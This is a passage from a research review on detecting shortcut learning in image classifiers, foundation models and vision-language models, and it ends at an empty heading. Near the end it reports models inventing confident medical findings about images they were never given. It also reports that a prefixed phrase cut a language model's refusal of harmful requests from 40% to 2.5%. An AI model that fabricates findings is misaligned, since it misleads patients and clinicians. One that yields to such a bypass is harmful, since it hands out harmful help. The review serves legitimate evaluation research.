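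The acne classifier encoded age strongly and was much worse at detecting acne in older patients, but the researchers found no clear pattern of shortcut learning. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that the data or labels may be worse for them. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence that no shortcut exists is weak. The correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a detection in the X-rays, and a p-value of 0.075 doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

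The test also detected reliance on race in a classifier for enlarged hearts. Some of the networks trained for that test were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so a developer could use one of them instead. But for a developer who keeps the original network, the test shows only that its training setup tends to produce a shortcut. Brown and colleagues say their test doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is. It also requires a record of the attribute and over a hundred trained networks, so it takes much more work than editing inputs when a reliable edit exists.

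### Tracing an answer to training images

Training data attribution starts from a test image and ranks the training images by their influence on the component's answer. A common definition of influence asks how the loss on the test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. With $L$ for the loss and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the influence function estimates this as

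$$I = -\nabla_\theta L(\text{test})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\text{train}).$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it for a large network takes a lot of computation. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, tried influence functions on images and found the results unsatisfactory. They note that the method tends to select the same odd or mislabelled training images for many different test images.

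They used a cheaper score instead, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{test}),\, \nabla_\theta L(\text{train})\big).$$

A training step that reduces the loss on the training image also reduces the loss on the test image if the score is close to 1, and increases it if the score is negative. Bacha and George then calculated how the score responds to each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the training image instead of the test image.

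One experiment used a network trained to tell sheep from cows. The researchers put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images with sheep but left the test images unchanged. The network learned to use the square and often called sheep without it cows. In one of these misclassified images, Grad-CAM, a popular mapping method, mainly highlighted the animal. It couldn't highlight the square, which wasn't in the image. But the most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the maps of those images highlighted it.

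The map could still have highlighted the square only because it was bright red. To test this, Bacha and George varied the proportion of training images with the square. The square became more important on the maps as the network relied on it more, even though its appearance never changed. This is better evidence that the maps reflect the network's reliance on the square than a single map would be.

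They also tested whether the maps find pixels that matter for learning. They kept only the 10% of pixels in a training image that the map rated most important, gave the network one more training step on that image, and measured the loss on the test image. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was statistically significant when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, but not when they kept 70%.

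To interpret a list of influential images, a tester needs to compare it with the rest of the training data. In the invented bear photographs, 95% of the bears stand in snow, so a random selection of ten bears would usually include nine or ten in snow. Finding ten snowy bears at the top of the list would therefore be very little evidence that the model relies on snow. The maps might help to show whether the snow matters, but using them requires the training data, which a company that buys a finished component often doesn't have.

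### Searching for a change that flips the answer

A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, for which the component gives a different answer. Unlike in a mutation test, the tester chooses the new answer instead of the cue, and a generator searches for a change that produces it. *SCE-LITE-HQ* defines the search as

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \ \text{ and } \ x' \in \mathcal{M},$$

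where $d$ is a measure of distance between images, $y'$ is the new answer and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. Without the last condition, the search would often return the original picture with a little noise that happens to fool the network. Most recent generators use a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise, and steer it towards images that the component classifies as $y'$.

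A person then compares the two pictures. If the generator changed the detector's output from "bear" to "dog" by altering the animal, the detector may be working as intended. If it replaced the snow and left the bear alone, the detector is using a shortcut. The person needs to recognise bears but doesn't need to know anything about machine learning or suspect a particular cue in advance.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) used these judgements to correct classifiers. When an edit changes the classifier's answer but not the real object, the judge rejects the new answer, and the edited picture goes into the training data with its original label. One of the paper's data sets contains 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, which a classifier must sort into two stages of growth. The stages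 differ in their layers of cells, but the more advanced follicles are usually bigger, so a rule based on size alone would be right for 82% of the images.

A classifier's reliance on follicle size would be hard to detect from a map, because the map could highlight the whole follicle whether the classifier used its size or its cells. The first image edits changed the follicle's size. After the classifier was retrained on the corrected labels, the edits changed the inner cells, and average accuracy over the four groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

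How well this works depends heavily on the generator. The table gives the average group accuracy after correction with four generators on three tasks. In the first task, the classifier judges the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of a large background. In the second, it recognises smiles, and the cue is a small copyright tag. In the third, it detects cancer in tissue images, and the cue is the hospital that made them.

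| Task | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smile | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Cancer | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

With ACE, correction worked for the copyright tag but had no effect for the background. Bender and colleagues say that some generators favour features that cover few pixels, which would explain this result. A tester who used such a generator on the bear detector might see small edits to the bear's ears and not learn that replacing the snow would also have changed the answer.

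A counterfactual shows one way to change the answer, but there may be others. *SCE-LITE-HQ* therefore generates several for each picture and prevents each new one from changing the regions that earlier ones changed. It also works at a higher resolution than older generators. On portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it revealed that a classifier for blond hair also responded to blue eyes, a correlation that FastDiME missed at a lower resolution.

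Flips caused by noise remain a problem even with a diffusion model. A second, smoother classifier confirmed only 44.4% of the flips when the generator followed the hair classifier's own gradients, and 86.7% when it followed the smoother classifier's gradients. Using the smoother classifier's gradients makes the edits more meaningful, but the search then follows an approximation of the component being tested.

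Speed also matters because a tester may want thousands of these pictures. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, describe a generator that changes one direction at a time inside a large pretrained image model and turns the result back into a picture. On the square task, it made about 64 pictures a second, against 0.02 for SCE, so 1,000 pictures would take about 16 seconds instead of 14 hours. But only 17.5% of its pictures changed the classifier's answer in a way that a second classifier confirmed, compared with 36.0% for SCE.

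There is much less evidence about the human judges. In most of their experiments, Bender and colleagues replaced the person with a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which a real tester wouldn't have. They compared different judges only on the square task, where a person's judgements improved the classifier, though less than the trained network's did. Random judgements reduced its accuracy to chance. Deciding whether a square has changed its brightness is far easier than deciding whether an edited tissue sample still shows cancer.

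## How often do explanation tools catch a shortcut planted on purpose?

When a tool indicates that an ordinary network relies on a cue such as snow, researchers can't check the finding against a known answer. They can create a known answer by planting a shortcut. They train some models on data in which a chosen cue predicts the label and others on data in which it doesn't, and confirm which models use the cue. They then give all the models to an examiner without saying which ones use it. The detection rate is the share of models using the cue that the examiner flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of the other models that the examiner flags. A trial needs both rates because an examiner who flags every model would have a perfect detection rate but would also flag every model that doesn't use the cue.

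The results also depend on what the examiner already suspects. An examiner who suspects that the model relies on a hospital tag only has to check whether the tool points to the tag, while one with no suspicion has to notice that something is wrong. Explanation tools would be most valuable in the second case, because a tester who already suspects a cue can edit it and count how often the model's prediction changes.

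### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier on only 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately planted a shortcut by hand-picking photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

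Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing explanations that marked the important regions of the same photographs. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25.

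The explanations probably helped, but almost half of the students had already suspected the snow before seeing them. Thinking about the same ten photographs a second time may also have helped. No student examined a reliable classifier, so the experiment can't show how often such explanations make people distrust one.

In a second experiment, people without expertise in machine learning chose between two classifiers that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned from the original posts, which contain accidental clues such as authors' names, and the other from posts with many of these clues removed. The original classifier did better on the held-out test (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). After seeing explanations from both side by side, people usually picked the classifier that did better on the new pages.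 This is more impressive than the result with the huskies, because the clues were real and the worse classifier had the higher held-out score. However, a developer with only one component can't make this kind of comparison.

### Three families of explanation on trial

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a much more thorough trial in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested attribution maps, TCAV (which measures the effect of a named concept) and influence functions (which rank training images by their effect on an answer). The models estimated a child's stage of growth from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class.

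They confirmed each shortcut with a spurious score. With $j$ for the class that carried the cue in training and $x_{\text{cue}}$ for the image $x$ with the cue added, the score is

$$P\big(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big).$$

The score is a flip rate that counts only changes from any other answer to the class that the cue points to. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores for all three cues and every class were below 0.1.

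Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything over 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for integrated gradients.

| Measure | What it compares | Tag: hands, knees, dogs | Blur: hands, knees, dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
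| Known signal detection | Faulty model's map of an image with the cue, and the cue's true location | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 |
| False alarm, ground truth | Sound model's map of an image with the cue, and the cue's true location | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | – |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound models' maps of an image with the cue | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models' maps of an image without the cue | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 |

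A good tool would score high on known signal detection and low on the other three measures. The maps located the tag fairly well in faulty models (0.79 for the dog images), but in the dog images they matched it almost as well in sound models (0.77). With the plain gradient, the maps matched the tag better in sound dog models (0.76) than in faulty ones (0.71). Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with their watermark. The maps did badly on the blur, even on the assumption that the examiner knew where to look.

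The cause-for-concern measure represents an examiner who doesn't know the cue and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert this examiner to the tag. The scores alone don't establish this. They were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But two sound networks might differ just as much, and an examiner with only one model would have no second map to compare.

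TCAV separated faulty models from sound ones when the examiner tested for the tag or the stripes, but not for the blur. When the examiner tested only legitimate concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would inspect, TCAV showed no significant difference between the faulty and sound models. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps. A method that automatically proposes image segments as concepts might remove the need to name the cue, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

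When a test image had the cue, the training images that influence functions ranked highest contained the cue more often if the model was faulty. An examiner could use this difference to detect all three cues, but only after choosing a test image that had the cue. A common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class. This share was higher for the faulty models, so an examiner who relied on it would have trusted them more.

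### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image.

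| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV had some effect on people who weren't told about the cues. They gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, one point lower than the sound model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and would probably not stop a company from releasing the model.

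Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these tools can identify reliance on a visible cue if the tester already knows the cue. They advise testers to use images that contain the suspected cue and to generate explanations for the class associated with it. However, a tester who can do this can usually run a mutation test instead, as the researchers did to establish which models were faulty.

### Information that people can't see

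Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures are hard to interpret and can't compare one kind of tool with another. They demonstrated this with artificial maps, where the measures barely distinguished ideal maps from pure noise. Ideal maps scored 1.000 for known signal detection and noise scored 0.965. For cause for concern, ideal maps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996.

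Their alternative is to train a second network, a judge, to guess from an explanation whether the explained model is faulty. Let $P$ be the distribution of explanations from faulty models and $Q$ the distribution from sound ones. If the judge sees equal numbers of both, its lowest possible average loss, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS}(P, Q),$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The divergence measures how much an explanation reveals about whether the model is faulty. In practice, the judge rarely gets close enough to the lowest loss for a good estimate, so the Explainer Divergence Score is the judge's accuracy instead. A score of 50% means that the judge found no useful information.

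For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise shapes in simple computer-generated images. They trained the judge on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The table gives the judge's accuracy with integrated gradients, influential training examples and a method that extracts concepts from the network.

| Images and cue | Maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
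| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Maps and influential examples were the most effective overall, and concepts were usually the least effective. On 3dshapes, the judge was at least 98% accurate with maps of images that lacked the cue and came from classes that never appeared with it in training. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of a problem in these maps. Learning a shortcut therefore seems to leave traces throughout a network, and a map can contain those traces in a form that people can't read.

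This is good evidence against the claim that the explanations contain no information about unknown cues, but testers can't use the method yet. The judge needed 140 networks with known answers, all involving the same cue. A tester who could build such a collection would already know what to look for. A more relevant experiment would train the judge on networks that rely on a square and test it on networks that rely on a stripe. If it still did well, developers could use it to screen for shortcuts nobody had named.

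### Later trials

Feature synthesis tools are meant to reveal cues that appear in none of the tester's images. Given a class, they generate an image that the network assigns to that class. To test these tools, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For example, a smiley emoji made the network label an image "bullfrog", and a fork made it label an image "cicada". A tool has found the fork trigger if the image it generates for "cicada" shows something like a fork.

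The researchers tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector. To test nine synthesis tools, they recruited 1,000 people to look at the generated pictures and choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Showing pictures from all nine tools together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

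Even these scores probably overstate how well the tools would work in practice. The surveys included the right answer in a list of options, and a real tester would have no such list. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to create very strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. Every network in the surveys contained the triggers, so the trial couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

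Trials from 2025 and 2026 tested newer tools, but it's still unclear how often they work. Bacha and George planted a patch in varying shares of the dog images, which is a better design than using one very strong shortcut. But they applied their training maps to images of ships with the patch, and an examiner who didn't know about the patch would have no reason to pick those images.

Bolaños and colleagues came closer to testing unknown cues, because they gave their audio pipeline no information about which cues to look for. But with only three clear detections in four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. They counted no false alarms, but only six classifiers had not learned a planted shortcut, so the false alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

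For text, Ravuru and Srivastava checked UNMASK against biases that other researchers had already documented. The language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on the papers describing these biases, so this isn't a blind test either.

### Checks against a null

Planting a shortcut tests whether a tool can find something that is there, but a tool should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. The simplest way to check this is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and run the tool again. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this check. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), it found that some maps still look plausible after the weights are randomised.

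Guided backpropagation follows gradients back through the network but keeps only the positive ones. Earlier work found that methods of this type can be insensitive to a network's upper layers. In the 2022 trial, guided backpropagation was the best of the four mapping methods at locating the tag, with scores of 0.76 to 0.88, so anyone who measured only detections would have picked it as the best method. However, its maps of faulty and sound models were also the most alike.

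The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 brain imaging experiment, in which researchers put the fish in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that had not corrected for the many locations it tested found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A tester who compares each of the 49 cells of a 7 by 7 attribution map at the 5% level makes the same mistake.

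*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates, report their uncertainty and test them against a null, meaning a model that lacks the mechanism in question. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the real model, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the same measure for $B$ null models, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

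With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048. The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers used to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still receives different words for different reviews, and some of that difference probably remains in its activity.

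A random network is too easy a null for detecting shortcuts, because a difference from it shows only that training had some effect. A better null is a network trained for the same task on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. Suppose a tester trains 99 such networks and measures how much importance their maps assign to the metal token in chest X-rays. If three of them assign it at least as much as the network being tested does, the p-value is 4/100. Training so many networks takes a lot of computation, and the tester must already suspect the token.

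### How many alarms would be right?

Even a tool with known error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and that a tool catches 80% of faulty models but also flags 20% of sound ones. It flags 8 faulty models and 18 sound ones, so the chance that a flagged model is faulty is

$$\frac{8}{8 + 18} \approx 31\%.$$

The test clears the other 74 models, of which 2 are faulty, so a cleared model has a 2.7% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the test. This could help a developer decide which models to examine first, but it isn't enough to justify accepting a safety-critical component.

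The result depends heavily on how common shortcuts are. In a trial where half of the models were faulty, 80% of the same tool's alarms would be right. If only 10% of models were faulty, the tool would need a false alarm rate of about 2.2% to match that. Researchers should therefore publish detection and false alarm rates separately, so that developers can combine them with their own estimate of how common shortcuts are.

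### What better trials would need

In most published trials, the examiner is told the cue, can pick it from a list, or uses a tool that the designers set up with that cue in mind. In a better trial, one team would plant the shortcuts and another would look for them without knowing the cues or how many models are faulty. The examiners would have to describe each suspected cue in their own words before seeing the answers. Flagging a model for the wrong reason should not count as a detection, because a developer who removes the wrong cue leaves the fault in place.

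The planted shortcuts should also be more realistic. A spurious score above 0.85 means that adding a tag nearly always changes the answer, whereas many real cues have weaker effects, are spread over the whole image or work only in combination. Some of the triggers used by Casper and colleagues were more like these real cues. Naturally occurring objects such as forks changed the answer in only 31 to 43% of cases, compared with 82 to 100% for patches and styles. Trials could vary a cue's strength and visibility separately to find where each tool stops working.

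Useful estimates of a tool's error rates require many more models than most trials have used. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 62 independently trained faulty models. To show that the false alarm rate is below 2.2%, they would need to test about 136 models without the fault and get no alarms. Each kind of shortcut needs its own estimate, because a tool that finds tags may miss blur completely.

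The committee calls for explanation methods that scale (Research Gap 5), so trials should also record how much human work each model takes. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, non-experts took just under 11 minutes over three rounds to remove misleading words from a text classifier, which then did much better on new web pages. Looking through attribution maps one image at a time takes longer, and people can't always be replaced. When Casper and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to identify the triggers, it did worse than people. If a careful examination took two hours per model, checking only the 26 flagged models in the invented example would take 52 hours instead of 200, but would miss the two faulty models that the tool had cleared.

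## Do large pretrained models need the same tests?

Many developers no longer train a component from scratch. They adapt a foundation model, a large network that another organisation has already trained on broad data, using a small set of labelled examples or written instructions. This may help avoid shortcuts. If 95% of the bears in one park's photographs stand in snow, the millions of other photographs used to train the foundation model will include bears in forests, rivers and zoos, so snow should predict bears much less well.

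However, dilution only weakens correlations that are accidents of a single collection. Anglers everywhere pose with their catch, so a larger collection of fish photographs also contains more people. A developer can also reintroduce a correlation by adapting the model to skewed data. The evidence so far gives no reason to drop any of the earlier tests, though some need changes.

### Shortcuts inherited from a pretrained model

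Foundation models for images often learn without task labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions. SimCLR (2020) and Barlow Twins (2021) learned to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same photograph. Each model turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a developer can train a small classifier on these embeddings.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined why such models treat two images as similar. (The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.) With $\Phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, the similarity of two images is

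$$y = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle,$$

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that traces this score back to pairs of regions, one in each image. It needs no labels, so a tester can apply it to a foundation model before anyone builds a component on it.

CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks depended on a text logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish. The LRP maps are weak evidence by themselves, since LRP also highlighted watermarks in networks that had never learned to use them. But Kauffmann and colleagues also built classifiers on the models and tested them on truck pictures with a logo added to every image, and on fish pictures that all contained people. The table compares their accuracies with those of an ordinary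 network trained on labels.

| Base model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, text features removed | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

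CLIP lost 4.5 points with the logo, while the other models lost almost nothing. Removing the internal features that responded most to text eliminated nearly all of CLIP's loss, which is strong evidence that it relied on text. The fish results are harder to interpret because pictures with people may simply be more difficult. The network trained on labels also lost 2.0 points on these pictures, so pretraining may account for 5.5 of the 7.5 points Barlow Twins lost and less than one of the 2.7 points CLIP lost.

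Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. Reading text helps a model match a picture with its caption, and a person in the middle of the frame is often enough to match two crops of the same image. Both shortcuts would still help in training on more data of the same kind, which is a serious problem for the hope that more data will dilute them.

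Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images. A Covid-19 classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It correctly classified every healthy X-ray from one source but raised false alarms on 40% of the negative X-rays from the other, which had also supplied all the positive ones. That second source had only 25 negative test images, so the actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive X-rays to written annotations. The classifier's own training data also linked source and label, so PubMedCLIP may not be the only cause of the false alarms.

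The study also covered fault detectors that learn only from images of good products. One of them missed 4% of defective products at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images. The detector had relied on fine-grained noise that the better method smoothed away.

BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a flaw of this kind can spread to every specialised model built on the same foundation. Bender and colleagues conclude that neither larger scale nor training without labels solves the problem, and cite pathology models that encode the scanner and the laboratory's preparation methods. (The two groups share authors, so this isn't an independent judgement.)

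### Answers about a missing image

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. In a benchmark, the wording of a question can be a cue because it may make one answer much more likely than the others. Removing the image checks whether the model can answer from the wording alone. This uses the partial-input baseline to test the finished model.

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford tested whether models would answer questions about images they had not been given. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models from 2025. The study tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* (2026). On average, the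 models gave confident answers more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that the image was missing. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, most models gave such answers 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without supplying the image, and its invented diagnoses were skewed towards serious disease.

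The benchmark scores cover only four of the 12 models, on six benchmarks. Without images, the four kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The table gives results for three of them on three benchmarks. The percentages in the first column were calculated from the researchers' counts. The last column covers only the questions that none of the three models answered correctly without the image.

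| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
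| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Asadi and colleagues say that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added. Their own results show two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro: MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, where images added 36.7 points to an accuracy of 32.1%. The comparison also doesn't account for guessing. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so GPT-5.1's 47.9% without images is only about 23 points above chance, less than the 28 points that images added.

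The last column is the most informative. It covers only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that gave the same answers with the image would score zero. On MicroVQA, which has five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. It probably repeated many of its wrong answers when it was given the image. However, the filtering also leaves a larger share of hard or badly labelled questions, and it removes many good ones because of lucky guesses. Three models guessing independently would eliminate about 49% of five-option questions, compared with the 77% that the researchers removed.

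A small text-only model trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays, beat the large models on new questions from the same collection and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions therefore contains strong cues to the answers. But the model had learned that collection's style, so its lead over radiologists is little evidence of medical skill.

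A tester should remove the image without telling the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy in most categories was lower than when they removed the image without saying so. Benchmark designers who use that instruction to screen out questions answerable from text alone will therefore miss some of them.

### Replacing the image

If a model answers accurately without an image, the wording provides a usable cue, but the model may still use an image when it has one. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes the same check for Qwen3-VL-235B. Adding images raised the model's score for stating the right chain of evidence from 26.9% to 39.3% and its final-answer accuracy from 3.9% to 7.8%.

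*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested models with wrong images as well as missing ones. Each question came with its proper image, a different image of the same kind, an image of another kind, or a black rectangle. The 14 models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, all released in 2026. With an ordinary prompt, the models wrongly answered in 57.3 to 75.0% of all cases. A quarter of the cases had the proper image, so the models answered about 76 to 100% of the questions they should have declined. Asking the models to classify the image first helped the more capable ones.

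Ahmed, Miah and colleagues explain this behaviour by the way people train these models. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), published in October, they compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. With $A$ for the answer, $V$ for the image and $Q$ for the question, the difference in their training losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

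The right-hand side is the mutual information between image and answer given the question. If most answers can be predicted from the question alone, this quantity is close to zero, and training only weakly favours a model that uses the image over one that ignores it. The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't trained to flag them.

Ahmed and colleagues added invalid images to the training data, with refusals as the correct answers. They trained ten open models this way, some with several random seeds. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers for 45.0 to 88.2% of invalid images; afterward, they did so for 2.9 to 18.1%. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as somebody else's chest X-ray. The training also led to refusals of some valid images. For one model, the share refused ranged from 3.5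 to 25.0% depending on the seed.

### Answering from sentence structure

Language models can also pick up cues in grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?".

To test this in a controlled experiment, they took OLMo 2, an open language model already trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained it further on 21,606 facts. Each kind of fact, such as a city's country or a band's genre, had its own sentence structure. They then edited the sentences in several ways and also put facts into sentence structures from a different subject. The table gives the share of correct completions for the 13-billion-parameter version. The examples illustrate the edits and aren't sentences used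 in training.

| Edit | Example | Usual structure | Another subject's structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

The model could no longer recall more than half of its facts when the sentence structure changed to one used for another subject, so broad pretraining did not prevent it from learning a spurious correlation from a small later data set. Larger versions did a little better, and the smallest scored only 53% on paraphrases in the usual setting. The random words produced few correct answers, so the Paris example is unusual.

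The evidence on finished models is much weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy on a sentiment task with synonyms fell from 69% in familiar structures to 36% in unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues couldn't see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a structure as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it. Prompts the model answered correctly will still do better after synonyms are swapped in than prompts it got wrong, whatever the reason for the original errors. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

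In the same study, putting a phrase from another kind of training task in front of 1,000 harmful requests cut the refusal rate of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 40% to 2.5%. This is a serious safety failure, but grammar may not be the main cause, because the model still refused 35.7% of the requests when the phrase kept its structure but its words were replaced with synonyms.

### Freshly generated questions

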